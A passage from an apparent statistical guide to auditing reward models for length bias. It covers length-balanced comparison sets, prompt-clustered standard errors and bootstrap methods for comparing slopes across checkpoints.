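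They then used GPT-4o to turn each comparison into two, one with a shorter preferred response and one with a longer preferred response. Most baseline accuracies on the new set were 60 per cent or lower. Balancing length makes accuracy a better measure of whether a model recognises quality. But a slope estimated on the balanced set is no more general than one estimated on the original, because the rewrites created another response distribution.

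Fixed sets also become less representative as language models change, and developers may tune their reward models to do well on a popular one. An auditor should publish the distribution of each feature along with the slopes, so that readers can judge how closely the set resembles the responses they care about.

### Is a difference between two slopes larger than noise?

The sandwich standard errors and bootstrap recommended earlier remain valid when the reward is curved, but Buja and colleagues derive them for independent observations, and responses to the same prompt are not independent. The auditor should therefore treat the prompt as the unit. For a within-prompt slope, let f̃ be the feature minus its prompt mean and e the residual. The squared standard error is then approximately

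Σ_x (Σ_i f̃_i·e_i)² / (Σ f̃²)²,

where the inner sum covers the responses to prompt x. The corresponding bootstrap draws whole prompts with replacement, keeps all their responses together, and refits the line each time. Both methods tend to understate the error when there are only a few dozen prompts.

The slope can still differ between prompts after the auditor subtracts prompt means. If its standard deviation across equally weighted prompts is 0.5, an estimate of the average slope from 100 prompts has a standard error of at least 0.05, however many responses the auditor draws for each prompt. Adding prompts is then more useful than adding responses per prompt.

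For slopes b₁ and b₂ from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both samples use the same prompts, the two errors are usually correlated, and this formula is wrong. The auditor should instead repeatedly draw a bootstrap sample of prompts and compute the difference between the two slopes in it. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error. The same procedure works for two reward models on one set of responses, or for weighted and unweighted slopes, provided the auditor recalculates any estimated weights in each bootstrap sample.

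For example, suppose the slopes at two checkpoints are 0.60 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.06. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.085 and could easily be noise. If they come from the same prompts and have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.054, and the difference is 2.8 times its standard error. The two 95 per cent intervals overlap in both cases, so comparing them by eye would miss the stronger evidence of a difference in the second case.

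With enough responses, the difference between almost any two slopes will be statistically significant. Buja and colleagues consider such differences uninteresting in themselves, because real relations are almost never exactly linear, and prefer to ask how a relation departs from linearity. An auditor should therefore report the size of the difference with a confidence interval, and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 points per 100 tokens may justify using one slope for both sets of responses. An interval from −0.4 to 0.5 does not, even though that difference is not statistically significant either.
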